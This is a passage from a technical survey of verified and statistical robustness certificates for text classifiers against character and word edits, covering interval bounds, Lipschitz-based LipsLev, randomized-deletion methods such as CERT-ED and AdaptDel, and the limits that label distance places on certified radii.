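Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments changed whole words, by deleting common words such as "the", duplicating words or replacing words with synonyms. For an LSTM that classifies SST-2 film reviews, with up to two changes of each kind, they found:

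| Changes allowed | Ordinary training: verified | Ordinary training: robust | ARC training: verified | ARC training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | 4.6% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplications and synonyms | 0.5% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Deletions and duplications | 1.2% | 65.2% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

ARC could therefore certify almost no texts unless the network had been trained with it, even though most texts were robust. Training with ARC reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 84.6% to between 80.2% and 82.6%.

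With that training, the method handled far larger sets of strings than enumeration can. Zhang and colleagues took the network trained on up to two duplications and two synonyms and raised both limits to five, which gave some sentences about 10 billion variants. Verified accuracy fell from 55.4% to 41.7%, and certifying the whole test set took an average of 3.6 minutes on one GPU.

POPQORN, an earlier verifier for recurrent networks, uses more precise bounds than ARC but takes much longer. On 100 sentences with up to three synonym substitutions, POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence and ARC took 0.17 seconds. For an ordinarily trained network, POPQORN certified 28% of the sentences and ARC certified 5%. For a network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% and ARC certified 67%, although POPQORN crashed on 45% of those sentences.

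Character edits would probably be harder for ARC to handle than these word changes. A duplicated word is already in the text, and a synonym comes from a short list, but an inserted character can be any character in the alphabet. Its box would have to span the embeddings of the whole alphabet, and the extra width would carry through every later step of the network.

Texts also have several times as many characters as words. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies systems that read text in images, notes that the loss of precision in LSTMs compounds as the text gets longer.

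### Transformers still need a fixed length

ARC's method of merging states does not carry over directly to transformers, because they do not read from left to right with a single state. An inserted token also affects the whole text at once, because attention computes weighted averages whose weights add up to 1, and a new token reduces the weights of the others.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers, which keeps the number of tokens fixed and lets embeddings move within a small distance ε. Attention is the main difficulty because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the text. The verifier bounds each product above and below by planes, which are easier to propagate through later layers than the product itself.

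*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improved these surfaces. Each limit on a product has two natural choices of surface, each tight on a different side. The paper's verifier, BuFFeT, blends the two and adjusts the blend until it finds a certificate or stops without one.

They tested it on transformers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact language model, changing one word at a time. With six layers, it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method could. Even so, they describe transformer verification as at a very early stage. A certified distance ε also covers a replacement word only if that word's embedding lies within ε of the original word's, so it is not a limit on the number of edits.

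Part of the difficulty is that enclosing a short list of replacements in a box can make the exact worst case much harder to find. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, one of the units that compute these weighted averages, with a fixed number of tokens. If each token can be replaced only by tokens on a given list, an algorithm can find the exact worst case efficiently. If the embeddings can vary anywhere within boxes, finding it is NP-hard even for two tokens.

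Ataei also developed an incomplete method and tested it on every attention head of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times as tight as those from standard methods that use linear limits. These tighter bounds apply to the output of a single head, so they do not certify a classifier's answer.

None of these verifiers covers insertions or deletions. Recent certificates that do, such as those in Huang and colleagues' *AdaptDel*, are statistical.

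## Certificates from limits on the effect of one edit

If one edit can change a classifier's margin by at most G, a text can be certified by running the classifier on it once, without checking any altered texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used this idea in their method, LipsLev. It takes milliseconds per text and gives radii of two or more for all three kinds of edit. However, it reduces accuracy a lot, and its proof has a gap for insertions and deletions.

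### From one edit to many

Suppose the margin on a text x is m, and x′ is k edits away. A chain of k single edits leads from x to x′, and each lowers the margin by at most G. The margin on x′ is therefore at least m − kG, which is positive whenever k is less than m/G. If k equals m/G, the margin could be exactly zero, so the certified radius is the largest whole number strictly less than m/G.

G is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a score can change per unit of distance. If this limit holds for all strings, we can compute it once after training and use it for every text and edit budget.

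In an invented example, a classifier has three classes, and the correct class, A, leads B by 4 points and C by 5. One edit can change A's lead over B by at most 1.5 points and its lead over C by at most 3. Since 4/1.5 is about 2.7, B can't catch up within two edits. But 5/3 is about 1.7, so we can rule out C for just one edit, and the certified radius is 1.

### A distance that allows for shifts

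We can find G for a neural network by following the effect of an edit from layer to layer. This requires a distance between lists of vectors that allows for shifts.

LipsLev uses the ERP distance (short for "edit distance with real penalty"), which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* traces to a 2004 paper by Chen and Ng. We add zero vectors anywhere in the two lists A and B until they are equally long, subtract one list from the other, and add up the sizes of the differences. The distance is the smallest total that any placement of the zeros can give:

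$$d_{\text{ERP}}(A,B)=\min_{\text{placements of zeros}}\;\sum_i \lVert a_i-b_i\rVert_p.$$

The number p determines how we measure the size of a vector. For p = 1 the size is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, for p = 2 it is the ordinary length, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value. The three versions of the classifier in the exhaustive checks use these three values of p.

The lists (3, 5) and (1, 3, 5) give an example, with single numbers in place of vectors. If we add a zero to the end of the shorter list, the differences are 2, 2 and 5, which add up to 9. Putting the zero at the front instead leaves only a difference of 1, so the ERP distance is 1. Inserting an element into any list gives a new list whose ERP distance from the original is at most the size of that element, however many other elements shift.

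If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and p = ∞, every edit counts as 1, so the ERP distance equals the edit distance. With p = 1, a substitution counts as 2, the same as a deletion plus an insertion.

### Multiplying the limits

Each step of the network has its own limit on how much it can enlarge a difference:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Embedding | the size of the largest character vector, or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater |
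| Convolution | the sizes of its weight tables, one for each position in the window, added together |
| ReLU | 1 |
| Adding up over all positions | 1 |
| Final weights | the size of the difference between the weights of the two classes |

The limit for the embedding follows from the fact that an insertion or deletion adds or removes one character vector, and a substitution replaces one with another. The limit for the convolution is a sum because each character appears once at every position of the sliding window. Multiplying all five limits gives G. If the embedding, the convolution and the final weights had limits of 0.5, 2 and 1.5, G would be 1.5, as it is for the second class in the invented example.

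Ordinary training does nothing to keep G small. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide the output of each layer by that layer's limit throughout training, so G is never more than 1. A margin of 2.3 then gives a radius of 2, and training can increase the radius only by widening the margin. After training, the divisions can become part of the weights, so they don't slow the classifier down. This design needed an unusually large learning rate. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 1,000 and settled on 100.

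### A gap in the proof

The limit for the convolution is correct for substitutions but can be too low for insertions and deletions. A substitution changes one entry in each window that contains the character, while a deletion also moves the neighbouring characters to new positions in those windows.

The proof by Abad Rocamora and colleagues uses the best alignment of the two texts for each position in the window separately. But comparing the convolution's outputs requires a single alignment for all positions, which can give a larger total.

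A small example shows that the formula can fail. Take a long text "abababab…", where "a" has the value ½ and "b" has the value −½. A filter reads eight characters at a time, multiplies them alternately by 1 and −1, adds up the results and applies ReLU. It gives 4 for "abababab" and 0 for "babababa". Now delete one "b" from the middle:

1. Eight windows contained this "b". Four of them gave 4 and the others gave 0, so together they contributed 16.
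2. After the deletion, seven windows include both letters of the new pair "aa". They give 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3, which add up to 6.
3. The total over all positions has therefore changed by 10.

The formula allows a change of at most 8, since the eight weights each have size 1 and the distance between "a" and "b" is 1.

We can repair the limit by pairing the windows before and after the edit and counting every position at which they can differ. Write K_j for the weight table at position j of the window, and choose a position c near the middle. The repaired limit is

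$$\sum_j \lVert K_j\rVert_p\,\bigl(1+|j-c|\bigr),$$

while the original formula adds up the sizes alone. If all positions have weights of the same size, the repaired limit is 2.2 times the original for the five-character windows used on SST-2, and 3.5 times for the ten-character windows used on AG-News. An AG-News text would then need more than 3.5 times the original G as its margin to be certified for even one edit.

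Any particular certificate may still be correct despite the gap, because trained networks may never come close to the worst case. For one edit, the exhaustive check gives the exact robust accuracy, and the share of texts that LipsLev certified was below it in all twelve comparisons. For two or more edits there is no such test, so the published figures are not proven lower bounds until someone recomputes the radii with a valid limit.

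### What LipsLev certified

For each dataset, the table shows the version of the classifier with the highest verified accuracy at k = 2. The last column is the time LipsLev takes per text.

| Dataset | Verified, k = 1 | Exact, k = 1 | Verified, k = 2 | Under Charmer, k = 2 | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38.80% | 62.07% | 13.93% | 46.47% | 9.7 |
| SST-2 | 18.69% | 45.22% | 1.83% | 26.11% | 2.2 |
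| IMDB | 28.73% | 61.00% | 6.80% | 52.20% | 2.7 |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 91.33% | 92.00% | 75.33% | 79.33% | 14 |

The time does not depend on the edit budget, because a larger budget only means comparing the same margin with a larger multiple of G. At k = 1, the exhaustive check took between 900 and 138,000 times as long.

LipsLev certified more AG-News texts at k = 1 than the adapted interval method did, the same number on Fake-News, and fewer on SST-2 and IMDB. The difference was largest on IMDB, where one version of the classifier had a verified accuracy of 31.4% with LipsLev and 61.5% with the interval method.

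For AG-News at k = 2, the true robust accuracy is between 13.93% and 46.47% if the certificates are valid. At k = 1, the exact value was 23 points above LipsLev's figure and 0.13 points below Charmer's. The true value at k = 2 is therefore probably much closer to 46% than to 14%, unless Charmer misses many harmful pairs of edits.

LipsLev is fast enough to test larger budgets. For 1,000 Fake-News articles, the version with p = 1 had 95.9% accuracy on unaltered text and the following verified accuracy:

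| Edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified** | 88.9% | 76.0% | 56.3% | 38.5% | 24.1% | 15.8% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.3% |

The other two versions had slightly lower figures. An article of only 1,000 characters, with an alphabet of 27, has about 5 × 10⁴⁰ strings within ten edits.

This method suits long articles, because their margins can be larger while G stays the same. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that short texts were harder to certify on AG-News and SST-2.

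### The cost in accuracy

On held-out SST-2 sentences, training with G limited to 1 reduced accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%. Always choosing the more common class gives about 56%, so the networks lost most of their advantage over a constant answer. For the best of these networks, LipsLev could certify fewer than one in five test sentences at k = 1 and fewer than one in fifty at k = 2. It could not certify any answers from the ordinarily trained networks.

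The researchers trained networks with one to four convolutional layers on both datasets, and accuracy and verified accuracy fell as they added layers. The decline was smaller for p = 2. They suspect that the limits weaken the training signal as it passes back through the layers, and describe this as an open problem.

### Why the product is too cautious

Multiplying the limits assumes that an edit has the worst possible effect on every layer at once. Suppose one layer doubles only the first of two numbers, and the next layer doubles only the second. Each layer can double the size of a change, so the product of their limits is 4. But together the two layers double each number once, so the true limit is 2.

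In a text classifier, the character with the most unusual embedding may not be the one that changes the convolution's output most, and the filters whose outputs change may have little influence on the final scores. ReLU may also remove part of the change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call the product of layer limits too pessimistic for networks trained in the usual way. They add that a better estimate alone is not enough, because ordinary training doesn't push the boundary between classes away from the texts.

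Computing a limit for edits to one particular text can reduce the caution. For example, if the original contains no "z", no edit can replace an original "z" with another letter, so the limit doesn't have to allow for that change. This limit is never larger than the general one, but it is valid only for certificates around that text.

The looseness also depends on the type of layer. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which turn or reflect a vector without changing its length, so multiplying their limits adds no looseness. With this design, Lipschitz certificates now work for image classifiers with billions of parameters, but they don't solve the problem of shifted text.

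### Tokenizers and attention

LipsLev certifies networks that take characters as input, whereas most language models take tokens. To apply the method to token-based models, we would first need a limit on how many tokens one character edit can change.

*The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2026) proves such a limit for a common type of tokenizer, which starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs. After m merging passes, one edit to the text can cause at most F₂ₘ₊₂ edits to the token sequence, where Fₖ is the k-th Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …). The limit is 3 for one pass and about 268 million for 20 passes. Multiplying G by such a large number would leave almost no text with a certificate.

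In practice, an edit usually changes the token sequence far less, but no small constant bounds the change for all tokenizers of this type. The same work constructs dictionaries with k merging rules for which adding one symbol at the front of a text changes the token sequence by k edits.

Self-attention is also difficult because one inserted token can change the output at every position. Suppose that a text has 100 tokens with equal attention scores, and we insert a token that scores 10 points higher than the others at every position. Softmax gives the new token a weight of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 100), or 99.5%. The outputs at all 100 original positions then come almost entirely from the new token. The ERP distance adds up the changes at all positions, so a valid limit has to allow for all of them.

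A fixed vocabulary bounds the scores in the first attention layer, but the Lipschitz constant can still grow exponentially with the largest gap between those scores. *LipNeXt* avoids this problem by not using attention. In their 2025 conference talk, Abad Rocamora and colleagues listed Lipschitz constants for tokenizers and self-attention, and scaling the method to larger models, among the open challenges.

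## Statistical certificates from randomized deletion

Randomized deletion treats the network as a black box and certifies a vote over randomly shortened copies of a text, whereas LipsLev follows an edit through the network's layers. Texts a few edits apart have many of these copies in common, so their votes can't differ much. The method works for full-size language models and covers all three kinds of edit.

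The three main methods come from the same research group. RS-Del (2023) was developed for malware detection, CERT-ED (2024) adapted it to text, and AdaptDel (2025) adjusts it to texts of different lengths.

### The vote

CERT-ED works on whole words and goes through these steps:

1. Split the text into words at the spaces.
2. Delete each word with probability p, independently of the others, and keep the rest in order.
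3. Run the network on what is left.
4. Repeat this for many copies. The class with the most votes is the answer.
5. Make a second, larger batch of copies. From its votes, compute a lower limit on the winner's share and an upper limit on the runner-up's, and work out the radius from these limits.

If the two batches of copies disagree about the winner, the method reports a radius of zero.

With p = 0.8, "the film is slow at first but the last hour is superb" might shrink to "film hour superb" in one copy and "slow the" in another. A network trained on whole texts usually does badly on such fragments. Huang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on randomly shortened texts.

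The certificate, which holds with 95% confidence, covers only this vote, so the network underneath may still change its answer after a single edit.

### Why similar texts get similar votes

The texts "a bold film" and "a cold film" differ in one word. Once that word is deleted, both texts have the same possible copies ("a film", "a", "film" and the empty text), with the same probabilities. With p = 0.9, the word is missing from nine in ten copies of either text, so the network's votes can differ only in the remaining tenth.

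If k words differ, a copy lacks all of them with probability pᵏ. Let C be the share of votes that a class gets among these shared copies, and let D and D′ be its shares among the other copies of the two texts. Its total shares are then

$$p^kC+(1-p^k)D \quad\text{and}\quad p^kC+(1-p^k)D'.$$

Since D and D′ lie between 0 and 1, the totals differ by at most 1 − pᵏ. In the worst case, the winner loses this much and the runner-up gains it. If the winner's share is s₁ and the runner-up's is s₂, the answer cannot change as long as s₁ − s₂ is greater than 2(1 − pᵏ). Solving for k gives the radius in CERT-ED:

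$$\left\lfloor \log_p\frac{2+s_2-s_1}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The logarithm to base p counts how many times we can multiply 1 by p before reaching the number in question.

Suppose p = 0.9, the winner has at least 95% of the votes and the runner-up has at most 4%. Five substitutions can move each share by up to 41 points, which leaves the winner with at least 54% and the runner-up with at most 45%. Six can move each share by up to 47 points, and then the runner-up could win by 51% to 48%. The radius is therefore 5.

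The same argument covers insertions. If we add a word to a text, the copies that lack the new word are identical to copies of the original. The shift in word positions that defeats interval bounds doesn't matter here, because the network receives only the surviving words, not their old positions. For a mixture of edits, the shared copies are those made from the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order. An insertion or deletion leaves an unmatched word in only one of the texts, while a substitution leaves one in each. Huang and colleagues prove that k substitutions are the worst case, so the formula covers every combination of k edits.

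*RS-Del* can protect against insertions and substitutions even though it makes only deletions. Huang and colleagues explain that the random changes don't have to match the adversary's, as long as they make similar texts produce similar collections of copies. Deletion also shortens the copies, which saves computing time.

### The ceiling

The formula limits the radius even if every copy gets the same answer. With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, it gives

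$$\log_p\tfrac12,$$

so the radius can be at most 3 for p = 0.8, 6 for p = 0.9 and 13 for p = 0.95. Classifying more copies doesn't raise this ceiling.

Any proof that uses only the votes on the normal text is subject to this ceiling, because it can't rule out a network that gives the wrong answer whenever its input contains the word "xyzzy" and the right answer otherwise. On a normal text, such a network's vote is unanimous. If seven words are replaced with "xyzzy" and p = 0.9, the chance that a copy contains none of the seven is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the wrong answer wins with 52% of the votes.

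Certifying k edits requires pᵏ to be greater than ½. The share of words that survive, 1 − p, must then be less than about 0.69/k, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The network must therefore classify a text of n words from about 0.69n/k of them on average. A 38-word news item leaves about eight words for three edits and fewer than three for ten edits. A 385-word article leaves about 26 words for ten edits. The number of edits that can be certified thus depends on how few words are enough to classify the text.

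This also explains why CERT-ED's experiments delete words. The method works for characters too, but with p = 0.8 a five-letter word would survive intact in only one copy out of 3,125 on average.

An adversary who can only insert words is much easier to resist. The text that arrives then contains the whole original, so if its copies all get the same answer, most copies of the original must get that answer too. The radius becomes

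$$\left\lfloor\log_p(1+s_2-s_1)\right\rfloor,$$

which has no ceiling apart from the one that sampling imposes. If all 4,000 copies in the second batch agree and each share's limit holds with 97.5% confidence, the radius for p = 0.9 is 59 inserted words, compared with 6 edits of any kind.

### First use: malware

Huang and colleagues first tested the idea on MalConv, a network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes. The 91% verified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes comes from this test. Verifying each file took on the order of 1,000 runs of the network, whereas checking every string within that radius would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸.

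If both classes need the same share of votes to win, certifying a radius of 128 requires deleting more than 99.4% of the bytes. The network then receives about one byte in 185. For a one-megabyte file, this still leaves about 5,400 bytes, far more than the eight words left of a news item.

RS-Del also lets the defender set a different threshold for each class. Malware authors want their programs to look harmless, but few people want the reverse, so a defender can accept smaller radii for harmless files in exchange for larger ones for malware. If attackers change whole machine instructions, the method can delete instructions instead of bytes, so that one edit covers any change within an instruction.

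### Word edits in five kinds of text

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on AG-News, IMDB and three datasets where someone might have a reason to fool the classifier: SpamAssassin (spam and legitimate emails), LUN (reliable and unreliable news) and SatNews (real and satirical news). The table gives the median certified radius in words, with accuracy on unaltered text in brackets.

| Words deleted | Ceiling | AG-News | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN | SatNews |
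|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average length* | | *38 words* | *231* | *228* | *270* | *385* |
| None | – | – (94.8%) | – (93.5%) | – (98.0%) | – (99.2%) | – (94.2%) |
| 60% | 1 | 1 (95.1%) | 1 (93.2%) | 1 (98.5%) | 1 (99.3%) | 1 (96.5%) |
| 80% | 3 | 2 (93.3%) | 1 (89.6%) | 3 (97.8%) | 3 (98.9%) | 2 (95.6%) |
| 90% | 6 | 3 (91.7%) | 2 (88.3%) | 6 (97.8%) | 6 (98.3%) | 5 (93.2%) |
| 95% | 13 | 3 (87.8%) | 3 (85.6%) | 10 (97.8%) | 10 (96.1%) | 8 (92.1%) |
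| 99% | 68 | 0 (25.1%) | 6 (68.0%) | 25 (84.2%) | 19 (86.9%) | 16 (85.8%) |

The main results use a deletion rate of 80% for AG-News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the other datasets, which gives medians of 2 to 8 words. Accuracy was 0.2 to 5.2 points lower than without deletion.

The medians of 6 for SpamAssassin and LUN equal the ceiling, so they reflect the chosen deletion rate and not how robust these texts can be. Deleting 95% of the words raises both medians to 10. Accuracy doesn't change on SpamAssassin and falls by about two points on LUN.

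Length alone doesn't determine the radius. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails are about equally long, but at a 90% deletion rate the median radius is 2 for the reviews and 6 for the emails. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single adjective, while fake news detection usually uses features spread across the whole text. Spam seems to be closer to fake news, since a few scattered words are nearly always enough to recognise it.

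On AG-News, a deletion rate of 99% leaves too little text. About two-thirds of the copies of an average item are empty, and accuracy is 25%, the level expected from guessing among four topics.

At a deletion rate of 90%, certifying one text took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds on an A100. That is hundreds of times slower than LipsLev, but the network is far larger than LipsLev's and loses much less accuracy.

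The vote also helped against DeepWordBug, an attack with no fixed edit budget that misspells the words that matter most to a classifier. Accuracy under this attack was 43.5% for ordinary RoBERTa and 56.9% for CERT-ED on AG-News, 30.0% and 49.9% on IMDB, and 80.2% and 94.3% on SpamAssassin. The researchers gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted a timeout as a failed attack.

They also worked out what the certificates of Text-CRS mean in terms of edit distance. Text-CRS moves the blank left by a deletion to the end of the text, and measures this reordering by the total distance the words move. Deleting the first word of a 38-word text moves 37 words one place each and the blank 37 places, for a total of 74. Text-CRS can certify a total of at most 38 for a text of this length. For any text of more than two words, its certificates therefore do not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary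 insertion or deletion.

### Counting the strings a certificate covers

Huang and colleagues define a certificate's certified cardinality as the number of strings it covers. To compute it, they assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words and use a lower bound on the size of the neighbourhood. They say this bound is usually about ten times too low.

With the chosen deletion rates, the median certified cardinality ranged from about 10¹²·⁷ on AG-News to 10⁵⁴·⁸ on SatNews. The estimate for small budgets gives a similar number for AG-News, about 7 × 10¹² strings from two edits to a 38-word text with this vocabulary.

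CERT-ED was compared with RanMASK, which replaces random words with a placeholder instead of deleting them and certifies robustness only to substitutions. On SatNews, CERT-ED certified up to 10¹⁰ times as many strings at the same accuracy. RanMASK did better on AG-News at a rate of 90%, perhaps because the placeholders preserve the length and word positions of a short text.

The certified cardinality is useful for comparing methods, but it understates what a CERT-ED certificate covers. The proof doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so a replacement can be any string without spaces, including a misspelling. Since such a string can have any length, a radius of one word covers infinitely many texts.

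### Adjusting the deletion rate to the text

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognisable. AdaptDel therefore sets the deletion rate by length, to keep about the same number of words in every text. For IMDB at a base rate of 90%, the target is 23 words. A 460-word review then loses 95% of its words, which raises the ceiling on its radius from 6 to 13. Reviews of up to 230 words still lose 90%, because a lower rate would shrink their radius.

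This makes the proof harder, because inserting a word now changes the deletion rate for the whole text. Every shortened copy becomes slightly more or less likely, by a factor that depends on how many words it has. Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the winner's votes come from the copies that the edits make less likely. They sort the copies by length and assign votes in that order until the votes add up to the observed share. The certification program then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions for one edit, then for two, and so on, stopping when the runner-up could match the winner.

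A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset, but it only has to run once.

The table gives the full comparison, including Yelp, a set of reviews rated from one to five stars. CERT-ED and RanMASK used a rate of 90%, and AdaptDel used 90% as its base rate. The published table lists the IMDB and SpamAssassin results under the wrong names, so this table uses the names that match the paper's other tables.

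| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Mean radius | Certified cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | No deletion | 69.25% | – | – |
| | RanMASK | 57.15% | 0.61 | 1 |
| | CERT-ED | 58.57% | 0.75 | 10⁷·² |
| | AdaptDel | 56.98% | 0.99 | 10⁶·⁹ |
| | AdaptDel+ | 56.22% | 0.77 | 10⁶·⁸ |
| IMDB | No deletion | 93.48% | – | – |
| | RanMASK | 86.87% | 2.33 | 10¹⁴·⁰ |
| | CERT-ED | 88.26% | 2.35 | 10¹⁴·⁵ |
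| | AdaptDel | 87.99% | 2.86 | 10¹⁴·⁸ |
| | AdaptDel+ | 88.06% | 2.77 | 10¹⁴·⁰ |
| SpamAssassin | No deletion | 98.02% | – | – |
| | RanMASK | 97.65% | 5.09 | 10³⁷·⁵ |
| | CERT-ED | 97.81% | 5.03 | 10³⁸·⁷ |
| | AdaptDel | 97.73% | 6.25 | 10³⁸·⁸ |
| | AdaptDel+ | 96.93% | 12.35 | 10⁷²·⁷ |
| LUN | No deletion | 99.16% | – | – |
| | RanMASK | 97.91% | 4.83 | 10³⁴·⁵ |
| | CERT-ED | 98.20% | 4.94 | 10³⁷·⁷ |
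| | AdaptDel | 97.88% | 5.65 | 10³⁸·⁹ |
| | AdaptDel+ | 95.09% | 10.69 | 10⁶⁶·⁹ |

The radii are means, so they are not directly comparable with the medians for CERT-ED above. RanMASK's radii count substitutions only. The last column gives medians, except for Yelp, where the median text had no certificate and the paper reports a quartile instead.

Huang and colleagues describe the gain in certified cardinality as up to 30 orders of magnitude. That figure compares AdaptDel+ with CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%, where CERT-ED is at its ceiling on both SpamAssassin and LUN. At a fixed rate of 95%, CERT-ED reached 10⁶⁷·⁰ on SpamAssassin and 10⁶¹·⁴ on LUN, and was about one point more accurate than AdaptDel+. AdaptDel+ improves on these cardinalities by less than six orders of magnitude. At these lengths, one more word edit multiplies the number of strings by about two million, so this gain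 corresponds to roughly one edit. Most of the improvement therefore comes from deleting more words rather than from adapting the rate to each text.

AdaptDel+ was faster, though. It took about two seconds per text, because it left less text for the network to read.

### One run instead of thousands

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues aim to avoid most of this computation. The defender runs the full certificate only on a few hundred sample texts, which don't need labels. For each new text, the defender runs the network on one shortened copy and approves the text if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold. Choosing the class still takes a small vote. In their image experiments the vote used 50 copies, so the total was 51 runs instead of 2,000.

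The defender sets the threshold using the sample texts that the full certificate rejected, making it high enough that the proxy rarely approves one of them. The defender then makes it stricter to allow for an adversary who alters the text to get it approved.

They tested this on AG-News with CERT-ED as the full certificate and an adversary who could only insert words. They aimed to approve at most 5% of texts wrongly.

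| Insertions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified by CERT-ED** | 98.5% | 89.3% | 77.9% | 61.8% | 38.8% | 14.6% |
| **Approved by the proxy** | 100.0% | 70.7% | 45.2% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| **Approved by the proxy only** | 1.5% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.3% |

The last row stays below 5% of all texts, as intended, but its share of the proxy's approvals rises from 6% for one insertion to 73% for five. Some of these texts may well be robust, since the full certificate can miss some that are, but at five insertions an approval is little evidence of robustness. The proxy is useful mainly for one or two insertions.

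A defender can also use the proxy as a first filter and run the full certificate only on the texts the proxy rejects. About 71% of the texts would then skip the full procedure for one insertion, and less than 5% for five insertions. The sample texts must also resemble future ones, which is hard to ensure for a spam filter because spammers keep changing what they write.

### From words to characters

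A certificate for word edits also covers character edits, but we have to allow for changes to the spaces. A typo inside a word changes only that word. A typo that adds or removes a space can affect two:

| Character edit | Before | After | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter with another letter | bold | cold | 1 |
| Insert a space | together | to gether | 2 |
| Delete a space | a part | apart | 2 |
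| Replace a letter with a space | notable | no able | 2 |
| Replace a space with a letter | a part | axpart | 2 |

Splitting a word changes one word and adds another, while merging two words changes one and removes the other. No single character edit does more than this, so k character edits amount to at most 2k word edits. A certified radius of r words therefore guarantees robustness to at least ⌊r/2⌋ arbitrary character edits.

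Applied to the medians for CERT-ED, this gives:

| Dataset | Main setting, words | Characters | 95% deleted, words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| IMDB | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| SpamAssassin | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| LUN | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| SatNews | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The conversion also halves the maximum number of edits that can be certified. With this conversion, a deletion rate of 90% can certify at most three arbitrary character edits, and a rate of 95% at most six. At a rate of 99%, the median certificate for SpamAssassin covers 25 word edits, or 12 character edits, but accuracy falls to 84%.

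The guarantee is much stronger if no typo adds or removes a space. A radius of six words then covers any six typos, and more if they all fall within six words.

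## Observations of language and typing: how many edits matter

Enough edits can turn any text into one that belongs in a different class, and a classifier that kept its old answer would then be wrong. The distance between texts with different labels therefore limits how large the edit budget can be. Within that limit, the most useful budget depends on how many errors people make and how far a spammer can alter a message before readers stop understanding it.

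### The limit set by language

Suppose that two texts, x and x′, are d edits apart and have different labels, and that the classifier gets both right. A shortest chain of edits from x to x′ contains a string at every distance in between, and the string r edits from x is d − r edits from x′. If the certified radii r and r′ added up to d or more, that string would lie in both neighbourhoods, and the classifier would have to put it in two classes at once. Therefore

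$$r + r' \le d - 1.$$

Changing "good" to "bad" takes three edits, for example through "god" and "gad", so the radii of "a good film" and "a bad film" can add up to at most 2. Both texts can be robust at k = 1 if the classifier labels "a god film" as praise and "a gad film" as criticism. At k = 2, each of these strings would need both labels.

Inserting "not " takes four edits (three letters and a space), so the two texts' radii add up to at most 3, and the smaller is at most 1. Other pairs are closer. "The film is now funny" and "The film is not funny" differ by one letter, so both have a radius of 0 if the classifier gets both right.

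The limit follows from the labels alone, so it applies to every method, even checking every string. A large certificate can therefore reveal an error. If a valid certificate shows that "The film is good" stays positive under any four edits, the classifier must be wrong about "The film is not good".

The limit is stricter when we count edits in words. Replacing "good" with "bad" or inserting "not" takes one word edit and can change a text's correct label. When it does, and the classifier labels both the original and the edited text correctly, neither text can be certified for even one word edit.

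### How far apart real texts are

Several datasets contain texts that people edited to change the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired online workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDB film reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Workers likewise edited pairs of sentences to change the label, which is whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

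In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew each dataset well make the edits. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim.

Some of the published examples are short enough to work out the edit distance by hand:

| Original | Revised | Edits | Largest budget for both |
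|---|---|---|---|
| Should uniforms be worn at school | Should uniforms be banned at school | 5 | 2 |
| one of the worst ever scenes […] 3 stars out of 10 | one of the wildest ever scenes […] 8 stars out of 10 | 5 | 2 |
| The man has no glasses. | The man wears glasses. | 6 | 2 |
| not all of the story makes full sense | some of the story makes sense | 11 | 5 |

The second and fourth rows are passages from film reviews. The workers may have changed other parts of those reviews too, so the complete texts may differ by more edits. In the other two rows, the rest of the input stayed the same.

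Whole reviews usually needed many more edits. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) measured human revisions of 76 IMDB reviews and found that word edits averaged 14.9% of the original length. IMDB reviews average 233 words, according to *CORE* (2022), so this would be about 35 word edits. Two texts that far apart could both have a radius of 17 words, but CERT-ED's median radius for these reviews was 2 in the main setting.

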